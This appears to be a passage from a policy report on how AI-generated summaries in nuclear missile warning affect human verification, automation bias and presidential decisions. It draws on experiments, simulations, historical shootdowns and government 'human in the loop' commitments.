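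Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the workshop, was more pessimistic in a paper he wrote for participants. He thought there would probably not be enough time to independently verify an AI system's inferences, conclusions and recommendations. He is very likely right about recommendations and judgements of intent, but his view is too sweeping for the simpler claim that a missile has been launched, because a telephone call can test part of that claim in a minute.

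### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers often propose that AI systems explain their answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of research on AI advice, argues that explanations help people catch mistakes only if they make the answer easier to verify. Otherwise they tend to raise trust whether or not the AI is right. This can still improve results where the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person follows it more often, but it does not help the person catch the AI's errors.

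A classifier's explanation might be that a track's speed and brightness resemble those of a known missile. An officer could find this convincing and still have no way to test it. A message such as "Detected by one satellite at 02:11; the Cape Cod radar should detect it by 02:19" is much more useful, even though it explains nothing about how the model works, because the officer can look at the radar at 02:19.

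Persuasive explanations may make it harder for operators to tell correct AI predictions from incorrect ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people saw only an AI prediction and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI, but not how accurate their decisions were or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw the prediction alone.

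The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower to respond, though response times varied widely. The researchers started timing only after the full explanation had appeared on the screen, so the real delay was longer. These results are exploratory and come from ordinary participants, not warning crews. They are still a reason to test explanations before installing them, because reading one takes time that an operator could use to phone a radar site.

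Showing uncertainty is more promising, if the display makes clear what the uncertainty refers to. "Three to five missiles" is better than "five missiles" when two of the tracks are faint, and it shows the officer which tracks to ask about first. But the same software produces both the range and the count, so the range can't replace an independent check.

The phrase "high confidence" is especially risky. In Marsh's account, it always meant that more than one family of sensors had confirmed the threat. A language model might use the same words for a high classifier score based on one satellite. Officers trained on the old meaning would then believe that radar had confirmed an attack when it had not.

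The colour and wording of an alert can also affect how an operator interprets it. In another paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists compared a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same activity, but the red box adds a guess about its purpose and a signal of urgency. Participants wanted more psychological research on how people react to such design choices. Until that research is done, fixing the colours and phrases in advance would be safer than letting a model choose them.

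### Twelve minutes to impact

Suppose an AI summary appears at the warning centre: "Five missiles launched from a submarine in the Atlantic. High confidence. Twelve minutes to impact." On Marsh's timings, the launch was two and a half minutes earlier, so the flight lasts 14 and a half minutes. Radar should detect the missiles between three and seven minutes after the summary appears. The other times and all the results in the table are assumptions.

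| Time left | What the officer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Opens the source of each statement | All five tracks come from one satellite, and "high confidence" is a classifier's score |
| 11:15 | Reads the status board | The satellite, its ground station and the coastal radar are working, and the radar covers this area |
| 11:00 | Starts the call to the president and telephones the satellite's ground station, while colleagues check the sun and known space objects | The operator sees three clear heat sources and two faint ones, with no obvious harmless cause |
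| 10:00 | Asks the intelligence staff | No crisis, no unusual movements and no announced test |
| 9:00 | Watches the radar | Earliest time it should detect the missiles |
| 5:00 | Still watching, if it has detected nothing | Latest time it should detect them |

The officer learned a good deal before radar could contribute anything. The most useful check took 45 seconds and showed that "high confidence" did not mean that two kinds of sensor agreed, so the officer could correct the phrase before it reached anyone else. This check was possible only because the software had kept a record of its sources. The telephone call also reduced the number of clear detections from five to three.

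None of these checks shows whether the attack is real. The lack of a crisis makes an attack less likely, but the equipment is working and nobody has found a harmless cause. Calling the president at 11:00 is therefore reasonable, since getting through can take about five minutes and the call commits nobody to a launch.

If the radar detects three missiles with 9:00 left, the officer is in a fairly strong position. NORAD's commander needs perhaps half a minute to assess the detection, so a well-supported report of three missiles is ready with 8:30 left, before the president is on the line.

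An empty radar screen is harder to interpret. Suppose the missiles are equally likely to come into view at any moment between 9:00 and 5:00. An empty screen at 7:00 cuts the odds of an attack only by about half, because real missiles would have a 50% chance of not having appeared yet. At 5:00 the same empty screen is strong evidence that there are no missiles, at least on an ordinary path. An officer who reported "radar has detected nothing" at both times would be accurate but misleading, unless the report also gave the time by which the radar should have detected something.

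The president joins with 6:00 remaining and hears a 30-second briefing, which leaves 5:30. How much of that is available for a decision depends on how quickly the silo missiles could launch. Marsh allowed at least three minutes to send the order and launch, but thought six was more realistic because of shock and confusion. If it takes six, the deadline passes as the president picks up the telephone. Blair's fastest figure of about five minutes leaves about half a minute. Only the three-minute figure would give the president time to hear a late radar result and think about it.

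Marsh's own submarine example allowed even less time, with 12 minutes from launch to impact. The president had three minutes to decide in the best case, and none if launching a response took six minutes.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Amoroso and colleagues argue that AI may not give leaders any more time, because verifying its output could use up the minutes it saves. Even a very accurate system could make a rare mistake, and the consequences of a false nuclear alarm are so serious that somebody would have to check each detection.

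This is a strong objection to software that needs a separate round of checks before anyone else can start work. It applies less well to the twelve-minute example, where the officer made most of the checks while waiting for the radar and while staff were reaching the president. Those checks did not delay the decision, but they did take up the officer's attention. A warning centre that had cut its crew because the software was faster might have nobody free to make the telephone calls.

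A summary that appears one minute sooner is useful if the officer can spend that minute checking it, but much less useful if the procedure requires everyone to act one minute sooner. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of AI in emergency medicine, cites research in which people were better at judging AI suggestions when they had enough time after receiving them.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time shortage. In nuclear warning the shortage is inherent, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. In other cases commanders create it by expecting people to keep pace with the machine. Their example of the second kind is the Israeli army's reported use of AI to find bombing targets in Gaza. Press investigations that relied on unnamed sources reported that the number of suggested targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source described spending about 20 seconds on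 each target, just to make sure that it was a man.

The two kinds can occur together. A commander can't change a missile's flight time, but a command can judge its crews by how fast they pass on reports, or let them skip a step in a crisis. The theatre warning system deliberately accepted more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles leave troops little time to take cover. That is reasonable for an alarm that sends people to shelters. STRATCOM's instruction set a much stricter standard for warning of an attack on North America, but Hayes points out that both systems use the same satellites and some of the same ground equipment. Faster habits and looser software could spread from one system to the other.

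### What the leader can check

A leader on an emergency call, like the president in the twelve-minute example, cannot open the source of a statement, read the status board or telephone a radar site as the officer can. All of the leader's information comes from a spoken briefing whose contents other people have already chosen.

The briefing also comes late in the process. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander in the 1980s called the conference that brought in the president only after reporting high confidence. By the time of the briefing, several senior officers have accepted the assessment. If eight people on the call have all read the same AI summary, their agreement is evidence from only one source, however reassuring it sounds.

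Assuming a question and its answer take 15 seconds, a leader can ask about ten questions in two and a half minutes, or two in half a minute. The two most useful would probably be "Which kinds of sensor have detected this?" and "What should we have seen by now that we haven't?" In the twelve-minute example, the accurate answers at 5:30 would be "one satellite" and "nothing yet, but radar should detect it within the next 30 seconds". Hearing those answers should make a president much more cautious than hearing "five missiles, high confidence".

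A president's questions to a briefer test the evidence only if someone has checked it. A briefer who had only the summary would have to repeat its claims in different words. The president's oversight is therefore mostly indirect. The president can find out whether officers checked the evidence, but this oversight depends on the officers having had the time, data and permission to do so.

The leader can contribute most by judging whether an attack makes political sense. A president may know, for example, of a secret American operation that could have provoked one. This knowledge could change the decision, but it cannot show whether the satellite detected a missile or something else.

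Amoroso and colleagues call an arrangement "a procedural façade of control" when a person formally decides but cannot act as a check on the system. A president with half a minute and a one-sentence briefing would be close to this. A president who hears which sensors agree, which do not and when the next evidence is due has a better basis for a decision, even with no more time.

The most conclusive check on a missile warning is to wait and see whether a nuclear explosion follows. The United States has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes notes that they report through a separate channel from launch detection. In the twelve-minute example, a president who waited for their reports would give up the chance to fire the silo missiles before impact, but could still order retaliation from the submarines.

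## How people respond to machine advice under pressure

Officers may not test a program's output even when they can. In the twelve-minute example, the most useful check was to open the sources behind the words "high confidence". An officer might well have skipped this step after seeing that phrase prove right a hundred times, or might have dismissed a true warning after seeing it prove wrong that morning.

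Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, for example by reporting an attack because software labelled a reflection as a missile. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, for example by missing a real launch that a filter had removed from the screen.

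Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which a person rejects a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

People sometimes follow bad advice because of procedure rather than bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out that an armed force's procedures may tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. If Petrov had followed the computer, as he said his rules required, most of the fault would have been with whoever wrote the rules.

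### Why people stop checking accurate systems

People have more reason to stop checking a system as it gets better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

This is probably because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. If software mislabels one track in 1,000 and an officer reviews 20 labels a shift, the officer will see a mistake about once every 50 shifts, too seldom to stay practised at spotting one. Kahn and colleagues add that AI mistakes often look plausible, so the officer may see nothing that prompts a second look.

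Accurate software is still better than inaccurate software, even if officers check it less carefully. In an invented example, one program mislabels one track in ten, and officers catch 90% of its mistakes. Another mislabels one track in 1,000, but its officers have relaxed and catch only 20%. The first program leaves an uncorrected mistake in about one track in 100, and the second in one in 1,250. However, planners may wrongly assume that officers using the second program still catch 90% of its mistakes. They would then expect one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 tracks, an eighth of the actual rate.

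In missile warning, nearly every alarm is false and nearly every dismissal is correct, so crews learn to doubt the software when it shows a threat and to believe it when it shows nothing. This protects them from errors of commission on ordinary days but makes errors of omission more likely.

In Northrop Grumman's proof-of-concept study, its filter removed 80% of false alarms. A filter that did this would make each remaining alarm five times as likely to be real, though still almost certainly false. A crew that knew the software had already filtered the alarms could easily trust the remaining ones more than that increase justifies.

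In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for a security think tank, Rautenbach expects decision support to make people complacent too. He writes that leaders' biases already tend to favour aggression, and that shorter deadlines and de-skilling (the loss of skills people no longer practise) would probably make those biases worse. This is a plausible prediction rather than a measurement.

### The West Point experiment

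Very little direct evidence existed on how military personnel respond to AI advice until Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They thought officers might rely on AI because they need to act fast and don't know its technical limits, or resist it because their education covers military technology and its responsible use.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. They first did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds, they had either 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

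After each answer, participants usually received advice and could then keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The comparison group was 702 people from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 using the same task. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

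Kahn and colleagues limited their main analysis to AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
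| Did not change the answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The modelled rates are a better measure of how often people follow bad advice, because they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

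Even 8.3% probably understates how often cadets gave up a right answer because of bad advice, since some of their first answers were already wrong. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, cadets gave up a right answer in about 11% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it.

The 45% figure is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the published total of 516 is close to an estimate of all the easier rounds with AI advice. 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of all rounds, which gives about 519.

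The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice. The share of people who rejected a correction they needed could be well below or well above 45%. The experiment provides decent evidence about automation bias but little about algorithm aversion.

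### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. One reason to doubt it is that, in their model, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If training made the difference, it was probably not by teaching cadets about AI.

The public's practice score was only 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. Some of them may not have understood the task or tried very hard, which would have given them little reason to stick with their first answers. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited completed the survey), and they took it three years after the public, when AI tools had become much more common.

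The two groups also differed in their attitudes to AI. Members of the public who agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed led by 7 points. The cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described it as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be outside the experiment, since testing usually makes a system more reliable. But the advice in the experiment was equally likely to be wrong under either description,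 so the reassuring one misled the cadets. A display that marked an assessment as "high confidence" could mislead a warning crew in the same way.

### From a survey to a warning centre

The AI in this experiment was wrong about half the time. A warning system would be right on nearly every routine track, and Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people would check it less, so the 8.3% could be too low for a warning crew. It could also be too high, because warning crews are more experienced than cadets and take a possible attack more seriously than a survey worth 0.1% of the points in a course.

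The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore doesn't show whether a crew would notice a launch that a filter had hidden. The easier rounds always gave participants enough information to verify the answer. An officer reading a classifier's label for an unfamiliar missile is more like a participant in the harder rounds, which the researchers had good reason to leave out of the bias measure.

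All the rounds were timed, and Kahn and colleagues do not report results separately for the 7-second and 10-second rounds, so the experiment shows how people behaved under time pressure but not how much the pressure worsened their performance.

Participants also worked alone, while warning staff work in crews. If three officers each had an 8.3% chance of accepting a wrong label, and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept it about once in 1,750 cases. But officers who look at the same screen and hear each other's opinions tend to make the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues propose testing teams.

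Little other research puts AI advice into a simulated nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network (2026) built a prototype simulation with AI-assisted inputs and uncertain information, and tried it at a workshop whose participants included military advisers. Such an exercise can help identify where human and machine biases might combine, but it is not a good way to estimate how often they would.

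### Playing the president

The best-known attempt to reproduce the pressure on a president is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's codes. The political scientist Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, built the simulation, which does not involve AI. In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes playing it.

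The participant is sitting in the Oval Office when a siren goes off, and a military officer leads the way to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia. The warning staff have high confidence that the missiles are heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos, and expect two million American deaths. When a general appears on a screen, the clock shows 12 minutes and 44 seconds. He says the whole silo force will be lost unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero.

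The officer lays out three options on paper. The most limited, a strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, would kill 5 to 15 million people. A larger strike on Russia's nuclear forces would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest, which also targets industry and the Russian leadership, would kill 30 to 45 million.

Borger took several minutes to remember that, as president, he could order someone to turn the siren off, and he worried that he had missed something important while it was on. He asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning. His aides told him it was impossible to know, though his national security adviser recalled reading that the network had recently repelled one. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only once the first missiles had landed and confirmed the attack. He says he then froze for the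 last few minutes.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner thought some had chosen an option just to get the experience over with. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles gives a lower figure, saying that two-thirds of participants launched even though they had heard that the warning might be false. The two accounts may not cover the same people, since Kütt was speaking while the research was still going on.

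Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says that the participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, and that the researchers collected the data between September and December 2021, but it does not say how many people took part. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024) describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, whose results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) for release in December 2025, which should help other researchers work out what share of participants launched.

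Weiner argued in a 2025 lecture that emotion and intuition dominate decisions in a nuclear crisis and that leaders may form their preferences on the spot (summarised by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, 2025). If she is right, the president would be unusually open to influence from what the briefing emphasises.

The launch rate is not a reliable forecast, because the participants were not presidents and their decisions could not kill anyone. Global Zero, which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project, and Borger thought it was meant to show that the president faces an impossible choice. The scenario also presented three launch options without mentioning that participants could wait.

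### How the list of options changes the choice

Weiner later tested the effect of leaving out the option not to launch. In a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025), some people were offered only strikes with different death tolls, while others were also explicitly offered the option not to launch. More people declined to launch when that option was listed. According to Weiner, those who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They apparently wanted to refuse but did not think of it.

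Extra options can also push people towards a strike. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post (a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM) and their colleagues asked Americans about using a nuclear weapon in a war with Iran to save American troops. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill two million civilians, more people chose a strike that would kill 100,000. Some of them had preferred not to strike when the smaller strike was the only alternative. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect, where a bad option makes a similar but less bad one look attractive.

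*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) similarly argues that the cues and biases that affect what people pick in a supermarket may affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. These surveys mostly asked ordinary Americans, who had no advisers and no responsibility for the result, so the effects may be weaker in a president, though a president would have far less time to notice them.

If software prepared options in minutes, as Cotton hoped, its list would influence the decision. The list could describe every strike accurately and still make a launch more likely by leaving out the choice to wait or by adding an extreme alternative. Human planners can do the same, and Borger notes that whoever cuts the options down to three already has enormous power. With software, though, one designer's choice of format could affect every list the software produces.

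### Patriot and the Vincennes

Two sets of shootdowns by American forces are the standard military examples of trusting a machine too much and too little. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had misclassified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

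The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The jet's identification signal was probably not working, and the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radar missile were too broad. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have helped them correct the mistake.

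In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The crews did trust it too much, but largely because of that training. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. That created millions of occasions on which a unit could misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate would produce some mistakes.

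The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military one. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat. Aegis had the right data but did not give the crew a clear conclusion to accept or reject. They seem to have misread or misremembered the data because they expected an attack,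 rather than because they distrusted the computer.

More scepticism about the software might have saved the Tornado, if the Patriot crew had also had another source to consult. It would not have saved Flight 655, because the ship's screens already showed the correct altitude and someone needed to read it again. A nuclear warning crew that feared an attack could also misread an accurate display. Software that compared what people said on a voice conference with the sensor data might catch the mistake, although it could also make errors in transcribing the calls.

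### The Iran war and the school in Minab

Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes.

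According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Kahn and colleagues report that an army unit using Maven before the war needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Working around the clock, 20 people could spend an average of about 29 person-minutes on each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, while 2,000 people could spend 48 person-hours on each. These figures show only the scale of the difference, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war and more than 20 people may have reviewed them.

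On the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi says it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, and cites it as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them.

The causes are still in dispute. Newsweek reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June 2026, The Next Web reported Dario Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the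 strike.

Each explanation would mean something different for human oversight. If a database still listed the building as a military site, a careful analyst without any AI could have made the same mistake. If someone warned that it was a school and commanders went ahead, the failure was in how the command handled the warning. The strike would be a case of automation bias only if reviewers skipped a check because the software had put the building on the list. All three could be true at once. The public evidence doesn't establish that automation bias caused these deaths.

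A similar dispute concerns the 20-second target reviews that the press reported from Israel's war in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting that the use of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reflected how much confidence commanders had chosen to require before a strike.

Targeting of this kind differs from nuclear warning in how much time people have and how often they make similar decisions. An officer who doubts a school's entry in a database can usually postpone the strike and ask for a new photograph, because the school does not move and the commander, rather than a missile's flight time, sets the pace. A targeting team also makes hundreds of similar decisions, which encourages people to approve them out of habit. A report of incoming missiles that reached the president would be so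 extraordinary that nobody would approve a response out of habit, though the crews who sort thousands of routine tracks every month might well become complacent.

The comparison is closer for a nuclear decision in a regional war, where planners might draw strike options from target lists that were years old. One option could include a former military site that now holds a school. Planners would have time to catch the mistake, but only if someone used it to check the targets instead of preparing more options.

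## What "human in the loop" commits governments to, and what would strengthen it

Seven nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. None of their public promises sets out what a person must be able to check before approving a strike, so a planner who forwarded an old target list without looking at it could still count as the human in the loop.

### In the loop, on the loop and in control

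The terms come from debates about autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of government statements up to July 2026, quotes a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012. A human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack. A human on the loop can step in to stop an attack, but the weapon can start one without approval.

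The difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop matters most when that person doesn't respond. Suppose software detected an attack and chose a response, but the line to the president was dead. If the president were in the loop, there would be no launch without approval, but if the president were only on the loop, the launch would go ahead because nobody had stopped it.

A system can also have a human in the loop at one step but not another. If a filter permanently deletes the tracks it classifies as false, no person reviews those tracks, though the president must still approve any launch. A government could truthfully call this system "human in the loop" even if software alone determined what the warning crew would see.

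Meaningful human control, an idea that campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised in the 2010s, is more demanding than having a human in the loop. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the person understands the situation and the system well enough, has time to think and can change the outcome. A president with half a minute and a one-sentence briefing would be in the loop but would hardly meet that standard.

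In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia opposed using "meaningful human control", "explainability" and several similar terms in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. Russia has an obvious interest in avoiding stricter rules, but it is right that "meaningful human control" is vague. Pakistan supports such control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but its statement does not define the term either.

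### Informing, deciding and executing

In a paper for a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed something narrower, the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

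Suppose a language model writes the summary from the twelve-minute example: "Five missiles launched from a submarine in the Atlantic. High confidence." The officers pass it on without opening its sources, and the president believes it and orders a launch. A person made the decision, so the United States has kept to the 2024 statement. The 2022 promise also covers what is critical to informing the decision, including this assessment, so people should have had some control over it as well.

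The table applies the same test to other statements. Most of the wording comes from the Arms Control Association's survey. The UN wording is in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by the association's executive director.

| Statement | What it covers | Does it reach the AI-written assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of nuclear weapons | Probably not |
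| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Human action in executing the president's decisions | No |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
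| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Human responsibility, and human control of weapons systems | Probably not |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems that include AI | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Probably not |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

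Some states have accepted more than one wording. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed a document from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul that repeats the phrase about informing and executing. France also recalled the 2022 promise in its report to the 2026 NPT conference.

China's white paper gives its purpose as preventing "unauthorized actions". That would rule out a machine firing on its own, but not a launch ordered by a misinformed leader, which would be authorised. The survey lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

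The broader promise is harder to keep than it looks. Software on a warning satellite automatically drops every reading below the detection threshold, and a dropped reading could turn out to be critical. Taken literally, the 2022 wording would require a person to control that step too. Governments presumably mean something looser, such as having people supervise the process or review its results. Under that looser meaning, though, glancing at the model's summary before forwarding it might count as human involvement.

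The American wording has also changed slightly. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report promises one "in all cases" for informing and executing them, but omits the word "actions". On a strict reading, one person somewhere in the informing stage would now be enough. The change may just be tidier drafting, and the Trump administration presented no new policy with it.

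AI is arriving first in the informing stage. According to Kimball, Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Correll did not specify whether that included missile warning.

### Laws and votes

Section 1638 is already American law, though it is fairly mildly worded. It sets out a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" certain principles, including the need for positive human action when the armed forces carry out a president's decision. It does not cover how the president reaches that decision.

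The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control of these systems, and to guarantee that the systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. The Assembly can only recommend these steps, but the word "operationalizing" is useful because it means governments should explain how they would keep control.

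Little diplomatic progress has followed these commitments. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. That year's NPT conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The main US diplomatic effort on military AI, a voluntary declaration launched in 2023, originally included the sentence about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but Kimball notes that the current version leaves it out.

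Congress may add a stricter rule. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These requirements concern the use of force, so they may not apply to software that only writes a warning.

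The House passed its own version of the bill in July. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on. Its short announcement does not mention AI, and negotiators can rewrite or drop provisions from either version. The launch ban therefore remains a proposal unless the final text includes it and becomes law. In any case, the June wording would not have covered the AI-written assessment, because a president who read the assessment would still have made the decision.

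Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a broader bill on 2 June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons and from selecting nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt the targeting ban. For high-risk uses of AI, the bill would also require a named person or chain of people to answer for the decision. Those people would need training in how the software fails, access to the basis for its important outputs, and the "authority and practical ability" to override it.

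Of these texts, this one comes closest to describing what a person must be able to do, but it has two gaps that matter for missile warning. First, its list of automatically high-risk uses includes nuclear targeting and launch but not early warning, which the defence secretary would probably have to add. Second, people would get access to the basis for an output only "to the extent technically feasible". An opaque language model could qualify for that exception, even though an officer most needs to see the sources when using that kind of software.

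### Whether approval amounts to oversight

Critics of the existing promises argue that a person can approve a decision without overseeing it. Someone asked to approve a launch can reject a false warning only if they have a reason to doubt it, and they may have none if the software has chosen all the evidence they see. Amoroso and colleagues describe this as a façade of control. Kimball accepts that the human-in-the-loop principle is necessary but calls it "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident. He worries particularly about automation bias, corrupted data and the false confidence that a tidy, combined picture of events can give.

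A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the person's ability to refuse. Suppose warning software would cause a mistaken launch once every 50 years if nobody could reject its output. If the president rejects a share r of the false warnings, the average time between mistaken launches becomes:

50 ÷ (1 − r) years

With these invented figures, a president who never rejects a false warning would launch by mistake once every 50 years on average. Rejecting 90% of false warnings would lengthen that to 500 years, and rejecting 99% would lengthen it to 5,000. A human-in-the-loop rule alone only makes it possible for r, the share of false warnings rejected, to be above zero. Better evidence can raise it further. Rejecting every warning would also raise r to 100%, but then the president could not respond to a real attack before impact.

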